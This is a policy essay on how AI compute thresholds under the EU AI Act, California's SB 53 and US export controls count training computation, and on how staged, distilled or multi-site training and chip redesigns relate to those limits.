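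Deciding whether to count computation that produces training material is harder. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games depended on what the model could do at the time. They would not count the computation a model uses to write text in advance that any developer could reuse.

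The Commission instead counts the computation used to generate such text, known as synthetic data, only if the text is private. The count includes computation used for samples the developer threw away. It excludes computation used to generate publicly accessible text, because developers may be unable to tell that text from other public text.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose a teacher that uses a trillion parameters for each token generates 4 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter, that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on the text takes another 2.4 × 10²⁴. The student's total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. If the developer makes the text public, the total drops to 2.4 × 10²⁴, although the student is the same. The teacher's own training doesn't count in either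 case.

Developers can also merge trained models, for instance by averaging their parameters, or build a larger model out of several smaller ones. If a developer builds one model from ten that each took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the Commission's method gives a total of at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would start with the training computation of the largest model alone, here 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and add any further training. They concede that a developer could use their method to hide computation, but they prefer it because the abilities of combined models don't add up as their computation does.

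| Step | EU guidelines, toward 10²⁵ | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts if the developer does it | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, except training the scoring model | Counts if the developer does it | Counts, including answers the model generates for its own training |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Excluded if other developers could reuse the data |
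| Distillation | Student's training and private data from the teacher | Student's training; teacher not mentioned | Student's training, plus running the teacher if its output is specific to the student |
| Merging | Training of all the merged models | Not mentioned | Shared base once, plus each model's separate training |

Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning might then report only the 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, although the total is above it.

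One proposed check is for every developer to submit two estimates of the computation used in training, one based on the model's size and data and the other on the chips used and the hours they ran. The chip records include all the computation, so a large difference between the estimates could reveal a missing stage. But for 23 models with both estimates, the two already differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In this example, leaving out the fine-tuning would make them differ by a factor of only 1.17, so a regulator would probably not notice.

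### One company or two

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model later gets another 2.5 × 10²⁴. If it has 100 billion parameters, that is about 13 trillion tokens followed by 4 trillion more. The total is

8 × 10²⁴ + 2.5 × 10²⁴ = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is 5 percent above the EU threshold.

If one company does both steps, the stricter obligations apply. The European Commission treats everything a developer does from the start of pre-training onward as work on the same model, even after release. It includes work that others do on the developer's behalf, so neither waiting a year nor hiring a contractor changes the total. (The total is so close to the threshold that an honest estimate could still fall below it, within the 30 percent margin the Commission allows.)

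The result changes if an independent company does the later training. The Commission normally treats that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Here the original took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the second company used 2.5 × 10²⁴, or 31 percent as many. The second company would normally have no obligations as a provider, and the first company's model is below the threshold, so neither would have to assess the finished model for systemic risk.

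Whether that is right depends on whether the guidelines have a rule for combined totals, and the drafting history suggests they have none for this case. The AI Office, the Commission office that supervises these models, proposed such a rule in its draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). Under that draft, the second company would have taken on the stricter obligations if the two amounts together exceeded 10²⁵. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks. The final section on modified models does not include the rule.

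The better reading of the final guidelines is that the second company escapes the stricter obligations, because under the one-third test it is not normally a provider. Under an annex, a developer who starts from existing parameters must include the computation that produced them, which would put the modified model at 1.05 × 10²⁵. But the annex covers how a provider should calculate a total, so it would not normally apply to the second company.

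That reading may not hold. The real question is whether the later training significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third test is only an indication of this. The Commission could decide that training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP made such a change. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.

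If the second company in the example used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead, it would pass the one-third test and become a provider. Under the annex, its model's total would then be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the stricter obligations would probably apply too.

If the second company can't find out or estimate how much computation the base model took, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed limit. For a base model without systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The second company used 75 times that much, so it would become a provider and have to supply at least the basic documentation, while a company that knew the base model's figure would have no obligations for the same work.

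For a single round of later training, the gap is narrow. The second company can add at most a third of the base model's computation, so the total can't go above about 1.33 × 10²⁵, and it can exceed 10²⁵ only if the base model took more than 7.5 × 10²⁴. Repeated rounds could take the total higher. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission has not specified whether one company's successive modifications add up. Two rounds of 2.5 × 10²⁴ would come to 63 percent of the base model's computation, although each is below a third. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case successive modifications are counted together.

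SB 53 may leave a wider gap when two companies split the training. If the example is multiplied by ten, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just above California's threshold, and a company that does both steps is covered. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use on the model, so it appears not to cover a second company that adds 2.5 × 10²⁵. SB 53 has no one-third test, so on this reading the second company could nearly double the base model's computation without being covered.

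### Why the combined total was a blunt rule

The AI Office's draft would have closed the European gap, but it would also have covered companies that weren't trying to avoid the threshold. Suppose a hospital software firm took a base model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 1.5 × 10²³. At the illustrative rent of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the firm would have spent about $210,000 and increased the model's total computation by 1.5 percent. If the firm knew how much computation had gone into the base model, the draft would have required it to assess the whole model for systemic risk.

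The one-third test protects that firm. The European Commission chose a relative test because a given amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10²³ for one with 400 billion. The second developer would reach a fixed limit with much less data, even if both made the same kind of change. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

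Companies that don't know the base model's training compute face a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is easier to reach. At the same rental price, that much compute costs about $47,000. An ordinary business could spend that on fine-tuning and become a provider because another company had kept its training compute secret. The business's obligations would be modest, since it would have to document only its own changes and data.

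### Four gaps and the proposed fixes

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify four ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in the computation that the law counts. They wrote while Order 14110 was still in force in the United States, and much of their criticism is that the order did not address later training.

Pistillo and Villalobos's first concern is fine-tuning. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have trained a model to just below 10²⁶ operations, then kept training it and called the rest fine-tuning. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted large amounts of fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one round or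 several.

They derive the 15 percent from a scaling law in which prediction error falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation in the error is about 1 percent, so they look for a drop of 2 percent, which is large enough to be confident that the model has really improved. The computation must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent, which they round up.

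This rule would affect few ordinary developers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training, and by the end of 2024 the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos add that 15 percent of a run at the American threshold would cost over $15 million, which only large organizations could afford.

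The cost argument is weaker at the EU threshold. A company could take the 8 × 10²⁴ base model and spend $3 million on chips to teach it Japanese. That would add about 27 percent to the model's training compute, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵. Under the 15 percent rule, the company would owe the stricter obligations, even though it wasn't trying to avoid them and may have added no dangerous ability. It would not owe them under the one-third test.

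The 15 percent rule is based on general prediction error, so it would also miss some cases where a little computation improves a particular skill. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on a standard math test rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent as much computation as its original training.

Developers could also avoid the threshold by reusing existing models, including through distillation. A developer could train a powerful teacher model, never release it, and sell a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering any student whose teacher is above the threshold. Alternatively, regulators could lower the threshold about tenfold for models trained this way, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

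A rule that covered every student model would apply to many ordinary developers. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a model that a team of six trained on answers from OpenAI's models. A university group doing the same with a few hundred dollars of computing would have the same duties as the teacher model's developer. Developers might also use a teacher's output without knowing it, because the public web contains so much AI-written text.

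New York's legislature avoided part of this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a minimum would exempt the university group but still cover a large company distilling its own secret teacher model.

Dividing the threshold by ten is hard to justify from the evidence. A tenfold reduction in computation is roughly the upper end of what Pistillo and Villalobos assume. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction. At that rate, a distilled model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match an ordinary one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a quarter of the EU threshold, but the rule would treat the distilled model as if it had reached 10²⁵.

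Developers can also save computation by expanding a model. They train a small model, add parameters to it, and continue training the larger one, which learns faster than it would from scratch. In experiments, this saved 20 to 76 percent of the computation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a European threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models, or a stricter one of 2 × 10²⁴. The EU already counts the computation used in both stages, so a separate threshold would adjust only for the computation saved.

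Under the stricter threshold, a developer who expanded a model only to save money could therefore face obligations after spending about $3 million on computing, while one who trained from scratch could spend almost five times as much and face none of them. Better training data can also save computation, but nobody proposes a separate threshold for developers who clean their data well. A lower threshold for everyone would be easier to apply and would not discourage one efficient method in particular.

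The last gap is computation during use. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can cut training compute about a hundredfold and keep the same performance by using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation for each answer. They want regulators to take this into account but don't offer a precise rule. One difficulty is that customers often decide how long a model works on a problem. If their use counted toward the total, a developer could cross the threshold because one customer asked for a thousand attempts at a proof.

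### No documented case

Neither Pistillo and Villalobos nor Erben and colleagues report a developer that staged its training to stay below a threshold, and no such case is publicly documented. Erben and colleagues considered the possibility when they chose how to count models built from other models. They found no evidence that developers would commonly use staged training to avoid thresholds, or that it would save computation.

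This is weak evidence that developers won't try. The Commission has been able to fine providers only since August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Even if developers published their training figures, it would be hard to tell whether two companies had trained a model in stages for commercial reasons or to avoid the law.

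A developer would also find it awkward to exploit the European gap. A seller who splits an order pays extra postage but keeps the whole sale, whereas a developer would have to hand its model to a company that was not acting on its behalf, and that company would decide how to train the model further and whether to sell the result.

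## Training one model at several sites

A developer can also split a training run across several data centers, which train one model at the same time. This doesn't help the developer stay under a legal threshold on a model's total compute, because the total is the same however many sites are used. But a cloud company or regulator monitoring one site sees only part of the run.

Splitting a run does change the legal result if the threshold applies to a single cluster, as one did under the revoked Order 14110, or to a single customer of a data center. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required data centers to check the identity of any customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay written soon after the veto, objected that a developer could avoid such checks by spreading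 a run over a few facilities. If a run takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the check applies at 10²⁶, one data center doing all the work would have to check the customer. If three data centers each did a third, none would have to, although the model would still be above California's threshold for models.

The essay conceded that training across data centers with different owners might be impossible. Developers have since done it, though with far less computation than the leading models use.

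### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers train a model in many steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the software calculates a small adjustment to every parameter. In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. The groups then exchange their adjustments and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

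For a model with 10 billion parameters, the exchange involves 10 billion adjustments, or 40 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Specialized networks inside a data center can carry that quickly, but an internet connection of 500 megabits per second needs almost 11 minutes, and the chips may have spent only a few seconds on the step itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way on typical home connections.

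### Synchronizing every 500 steps

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from 2023, lets the copies differ for a while. Every site starts with the same model and trains it on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps without contacting the others. Each site then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites exchange and average these changes, a second algorithm uses the average to update the shared model, and all the sites continue training from the result.

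Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50. After 500 steps it is 0.56 at one site and 0.52 at another, so the average change is 0.04. In the simplest version, both sites continue from 0.54. The second algorithm can make the shared change larger or smaller than the average, which helps keep training stable. Without it, synchronizing less often tends to make the model much worse, because the copies' parameters diverge.

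Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a study of what these methods mean for regulation, work through an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. If the sites synchronize after every step, their chips are busy for

4 ÷ (4 + 60) = 6.25 percent of the time.

If they synchronize every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, the figure is

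2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 60) ≈ 97 percent.

The amount of data falls 500-fold. Over 10,000 steps, each copy of the 10-billion-parameter model would send 800 gigabytes instead of 400,000.

Later methods also shrink each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) synchronizes different parts of the model at different times while the chips keep training, so they spend less time waiting. SparseLoCo, from the same year, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each takes 2 bits for the change and 12 bits to identify the parameter, for a total of 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each site adds the changes it did not send to the next round's, so most of the information arrives eventually.

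In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced a version of DiLoCo for distant data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents it as a way to cope with both slow links and broken hardware. Each site works at its own pace, so a failure at one does not stop the rest. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that eight data centers needed links of 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the new method kept 88 percent of its training efficiency and the conventional one kept 27 percent. *Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Redefines Distributed AI Training* (Dicki, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

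Order 14110's definition of a cluster set a minimum link speed of 100 gigabits per second, on the assumption that chips with slower connections could not work together on a large model. Google's links were at least 20 times slower. The 12-billion-parameter model was small, so the assumption may still hold for the largest models, but a legal definition based on link speed will cover less as methods for training over slower links improve.

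### What developers have trained over the internet

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on chips from approved contributors on several continents. The Covenant-72B training run, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe as the largest of its kind, was open to anyone with suitable hardware. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, about 17 at any one time. Because strangers could join, the software tested samples of participants' work to see whether it reduced the model's errors, and chose which contributions to include.

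The table calculates training compute for these and two other models with the usual formula.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁴ | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience 40B, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% | 4.8% | 0.48% |
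| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.0007% |

Even Covenant-72B took less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and it would need about 21 times as much to reach the EU's threshold for stricter obligations. It is still above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, so the European Commission would normally treat it as a general-purpose model.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used less than a seven-hundredth of the computation. Its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped the run after about two days to save money. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes the run as a test of the system, not an attempt to produce a finished model. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to hold a full copy of the model, which took eight of Nvidia's B200 chips at about $50 an hour. Macrocosmos instead divided Orion-100B into 16 parts, so each machine needed only one older chip. The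 machines had to exchange data within every training step, and Macrocosmos compressed that data 64-fold to make this practical.

In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that trained Covenant-72B. If the model used all its parameters for every token and trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens as Covenant-72B, training would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below 10²⁵.

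The quality of these models varies. On a widely used test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent and Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in ordinary data centers with nearly twice the computation, scored 65.6 percent. Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. Consilience 40B scored 24.2 percent on the knowledge test, about the same as guessing at random among four answers.

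Open networks can also make it unclear who has to obey the law. If 100 participants each contributed 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to one model, the total would exceed California's threshold, but each participant would have done only 1 percent of the work. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer has itself used or intends to use, so it would cover the organizer only if the organizer counts as having used everyone's chips. That seems the natural reading when one company designs the model, runs the software and publishes the result, as Covenant AI did. That reading would be harder to apply to a network with no organizer. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network yet operated without an organizer, though several start-ups were aiming to.

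### How soon such runs could cross a threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest internet-based training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. These runs still used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest known frontier model, xAI's Grok 4, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If both trends held, the internet-based runs would take five and a half years to catch up, which is one reason Epoch AI does not expect them to do so this decade.

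Multi-site training runs don't have to catch up with the frontier to cross a fixed threshold. At 20-fold annual growth from Covenant-72B in March 2026, a run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP around March 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. But recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, the dates would be early 2028 and mid-2029. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the slower growth between them is a reason not to rely on the 20-fold rate.

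Organizers also have to find enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a network would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. Kryś and colleagues caution that this is only a rough guide to scale, because training a model places different demands on hardware. Epoch AI reaches a higher estimate by using the Bitcoin network, which represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, Bitcoin miners earn money from their machines, and a training network would need a similar way to pay its participants.

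### What distribution costs

Some of the loss is time spent waiting. INTELLECT-1's chips trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges and then waited about 8 minutes, so they were busy 82 percent of the time. Covenant-72B was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, but its chips trained for 20 minutes and waited 70 seconds, so they were busy 94.5 percent of the time. Orion-100B trained at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center and also paused for 18 percent of the time to combine its copies.

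The model may also learn less from each operation. According to Epoch AI, experiments with DiLoCo found that going from one site to eight hurts a model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then with 10,000 sites the developer needs

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

times as much computation for the same performance. A developer who could match a rival's model in one data center with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, would need about 5.4 × 10²⁵ on 10,000 sites. Under a threshold on total compute, spreading a run out this widely therefore makes a model of given ability more likely to be covered.

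The sixfold figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has tested the method on close to 10,000 sites. Kryś and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that DiLoCo can outperform ordinary training in some settings and that it works better as models grow. If so, the penalty for a very large model might be smaller.

### One company with several data centers

Large AI companies, by contrast, distribute training because they may not be able to get enough electricity in one place. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. A company can instead build several smaller data centers and connect them with its own fiber-optic cables, which are much faster than the public internet.

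Training one model at several sites can be nearly as fast as training it at one. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept over 96 percent of the speed it had measured with the same number of chips at one site. That test used about 3,000 chips, far fewer than a frontier run uses. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as trained across multiple clusters. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) reported in July that Google is also studying how to train on idle chips across its worldwide network.

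Much larger runs may be possible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests the limits with a hypothetical run in which several sites train a model that uses 4 trillion parameters for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this run would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 480 times California's threshold.

A regulator can easily identify companies like these because they build very large facilities and sell the models under their own names. Splitting training across their own sites matters legally only under a threshold for individual computing clusters, such as the one in Executive Order 14110, which would not have counted the combined capacity of linked data centers.

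### What cloud companies could detect

Volunteer networks and the largest companies mostly announce what they train. A developer is harder to detect if it rents chips from several cloud companies and tells none of them about the others. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the banking offense of splitting up cash deposits. They think methods like DiLoCo make it much more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also point out that these methods change where developers can use chips but do not reduce the number of operations a model needs. The total is therefore still worth measuring, provided someone can add up the operations run at each company.

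Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that the billing records and basic technical data a cloud company already has would probably let it tell how many operations one of its customers used and whether they went into training a large model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one set of tests in which software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. However, the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and accuracy falls when a run is spread across providers.

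Combining cloud companies' records could reveal a training run split among them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that these companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Software would first flag any job that might be training, based on its total operations, its speed and the links between its machines. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest flagging jobs of 10²⁴ or more, a hundredth of the threshold. The software would then add up each customer's flagged jobs, whether they ran one after another or ran at the same time and exchanged data. If the total exceeded the legal threshold, an inspector would take a closer look.

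Suppose a developer rents compute from three companies and performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each. Each job is below 10²⁶ operations but above 10²⁴, so all three appear in the shared records. Once the software finds that the jobs belong to one customer and exchange data, it adds their operations together, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, and flags the customer.

In theory, this plan meets the conditions that the American ban on separate lots failed to meet. The customer's verified identity connects the parts of a split run, one body sees them all, and nobody has to prove why the developer split it. Not having to prove the reason matters because developers have ordinary reasons to use several providers. Macrocosmos did so for Orion-100B to balance cost and reliability. Seferis and Fist accept that the software will flag some innocent customers, which they consider tolerable because so few companies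 can afford frontier training.

Seferis and Fist's plan assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies will be able to host frontier training and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. They think the main obstacle is getting governments to cooperate, since the United States, the EU and China would each have to take part. If providers in one country did not report, a developer could do part of its training run there. Cloud records also don't cover developers that own their chips, unless the law treats them as their own providers, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

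Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently, because the software would then have little traffic by which to link them. They considered this unlikely for frontier models, partly because the experiments they knew of involved models with at most a billion parameters and cut communication about 500-fold. They argued that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave enough traffic to notice. Covenant-72B synchronized every 30 steps and compressed each exchange 146-fold, together cutting communication about 4,400-fold. A frontier model would have more to exchange than Covenant-72B did, so Seferis and Fist may still be right, but their conclusion needs retesting with the newer methods.

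### Registering clusters by memory

Governments could also require owners to register clusters, as Order 14110 did for those above a set computing speed. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid registration. The paper recommends thresholds for both a cluster's computing power and its memory, along with chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblowing.

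In data-parallel training, every site has to hold a full copy of the model, even when a method such as DiLoCo reduces traffic by synchronizing the sites less often. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs several times more memory for gradients and optimizer states. A cluster with a tenth of the speed set by Order 14110's threshold could still have enough memory for a very large model, so its owner would have to register it under a suitable memory threshold but not under the order's speed threshold.

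One drawback of a low memory threshold is that it would cover many owners who train nothing, because running models for customers also takes a great deal of memory. A memory threshold also works less well against methods that divide the model itself between sites, as Macrocosmos did, because no single site holds a full copy. With those methods, sites must exchange data much more often, which might make them easier to detect in other ways.

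Barnett suggests that a memory limit on unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it were not, governments could lower the size at which clusters need monitoring, but they would then have to track many more owners and intrude further on each. Internet companies could look for suspicious transfers, though Barnett doubts that this would catch a skilled adversary. These suggestions are part of a plan for an international ban on training above a certain amount of compute, where missing a single run could be disastrous. California and the EU currently ask developers mainly for reports, tests and safety plans, so they would find it harder to justify the same degree of inspection.

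## Chip export limits, a hardware threshold that was worked around

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export the fastest AI chips to China, and Nvidia has openly designed chips to stay under the limit. The limit applies to a chip's speed, not to the total computation in a training run, and nobody has publicly documented a developer splitting up a model's training to stay below a compute threshold. Nvidia's response is still the best available evidence of what companies do when a government publishes a compute figure and a great deal of money depends on being below it.

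### Two conditions, and a chip that met only one

The limit comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its rule restricted a chip only if the chip reached two figures at once. One was processing performance:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

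The limit was 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Bit length matters because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give 4,992.

The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast links, so a chip with slow links seemed less worrying. The A100's interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip reached both limits.

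Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that the Commerce Department had warned Nvidia and its competitor AMD in late August, about six weeks before the rule came out. In November, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said that the chip met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. The company later cut the interconnect of the faster H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the H800.

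All of this was legal, and the chips were still very useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, arranging the work to reduce delays from the slower links. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for stricter obligations.

The rule was weak because it applied only to chips that met two conditions. A seller can escape such a rule by failing whichever condition means giving up less. Nvidia kept the A100's full processing speed and cut its interconnect speed by a third.

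### Performance density

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later by dropping the interconnect condition. A processing performance of 4,800 was then enough by itself to restrict a chip, so the A800 and H800 both needed licenses.

That change alone would have let a maker split a powerful design into two smaller chips, each below 4,800, much as a shopper might split an order into two parcels. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal a restricted one.

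Performance density is processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts, so a maker can't dilute the figure with cheap silicon from an older process.) The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters:

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

Cutting the chip in half halves both its processing performance and its area, so the density stays at 6.04. The 2023 rule restricts any chip with a processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it covers the half-size chip.

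| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| Half an A100 (hypothetical) | 2,496 | 300 | 6.04 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.91 | Not restricted | Not restricted |

A maker could get the half-size chip's density below 5.92 by adding about 9 square millimeters of silicon. BIS anticipated this with a lower tier for chips with performance between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6. To escape that tier too, the half-size chip would need an area of 1,560 square millimeters, which is larger than current equipment can print as one chip. Exporters could send lower-tier chips to China under a license exception, but they first had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to object.

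These limits still don't apply to chips with a processing performance below 1,600. A quarter of an A100 would have a performance of 1,248. Four such chips would match a full A100, but the buyer would have to house, power and connect all four.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is in the last row of the table. It fell below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400 by 32, or 1.3 percent. The lower tier also covers chips above 1,600 if their density is at least 3.2, but the H20's was 2.91. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found parcels bunched just under $800. The H20 similarly sat just under its limit, though in this case Nvidia had chosen the chip's figure on purpose.

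The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H100, but it had very fast memory and full-speed interconnect. These help most when a model is in use, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching parameters. BIS had measured arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, so its rule missed the H20's strengths. In April 2025, about 18 months after the density rule, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory speed, its interconnect speed or both. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That summer, the government reversed its decision and said it would grant licenses.

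### Limits on whole machines

BIS also restricts exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a cube about 35 feet on each side. BIS confirmed in 2023 that computers connected over the internet across long distances do not meet the definition.

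One exporter objected that a Chinese operator could buy a machine below the limit and quietly upgrade it later with parts from another supplier. BIS replied that exporters should evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it would keep adding known supercomputer operators to a public list. BIS also refused a commenter's request to exempt computers containing a single restricted chip, so even a general-purpose computer with one such chip needs a license.

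### A yearly allowance for small buyers

Export law has its own de minimis exemption for most goods. BIS lets exporters ship some low-value goods without a license but forbids them to split an order to fit the limit. It also caps what one recipient may receive in a year at 12 times the single-order limit. The American import exemption had no yearly cap, so one person could lawfully import $800 of goods every day, or $292,000 a year. A cap of 12 times the limit would have reduced that to $9,600. In 2023, BIS marked the export exemption as not available for AI chips.

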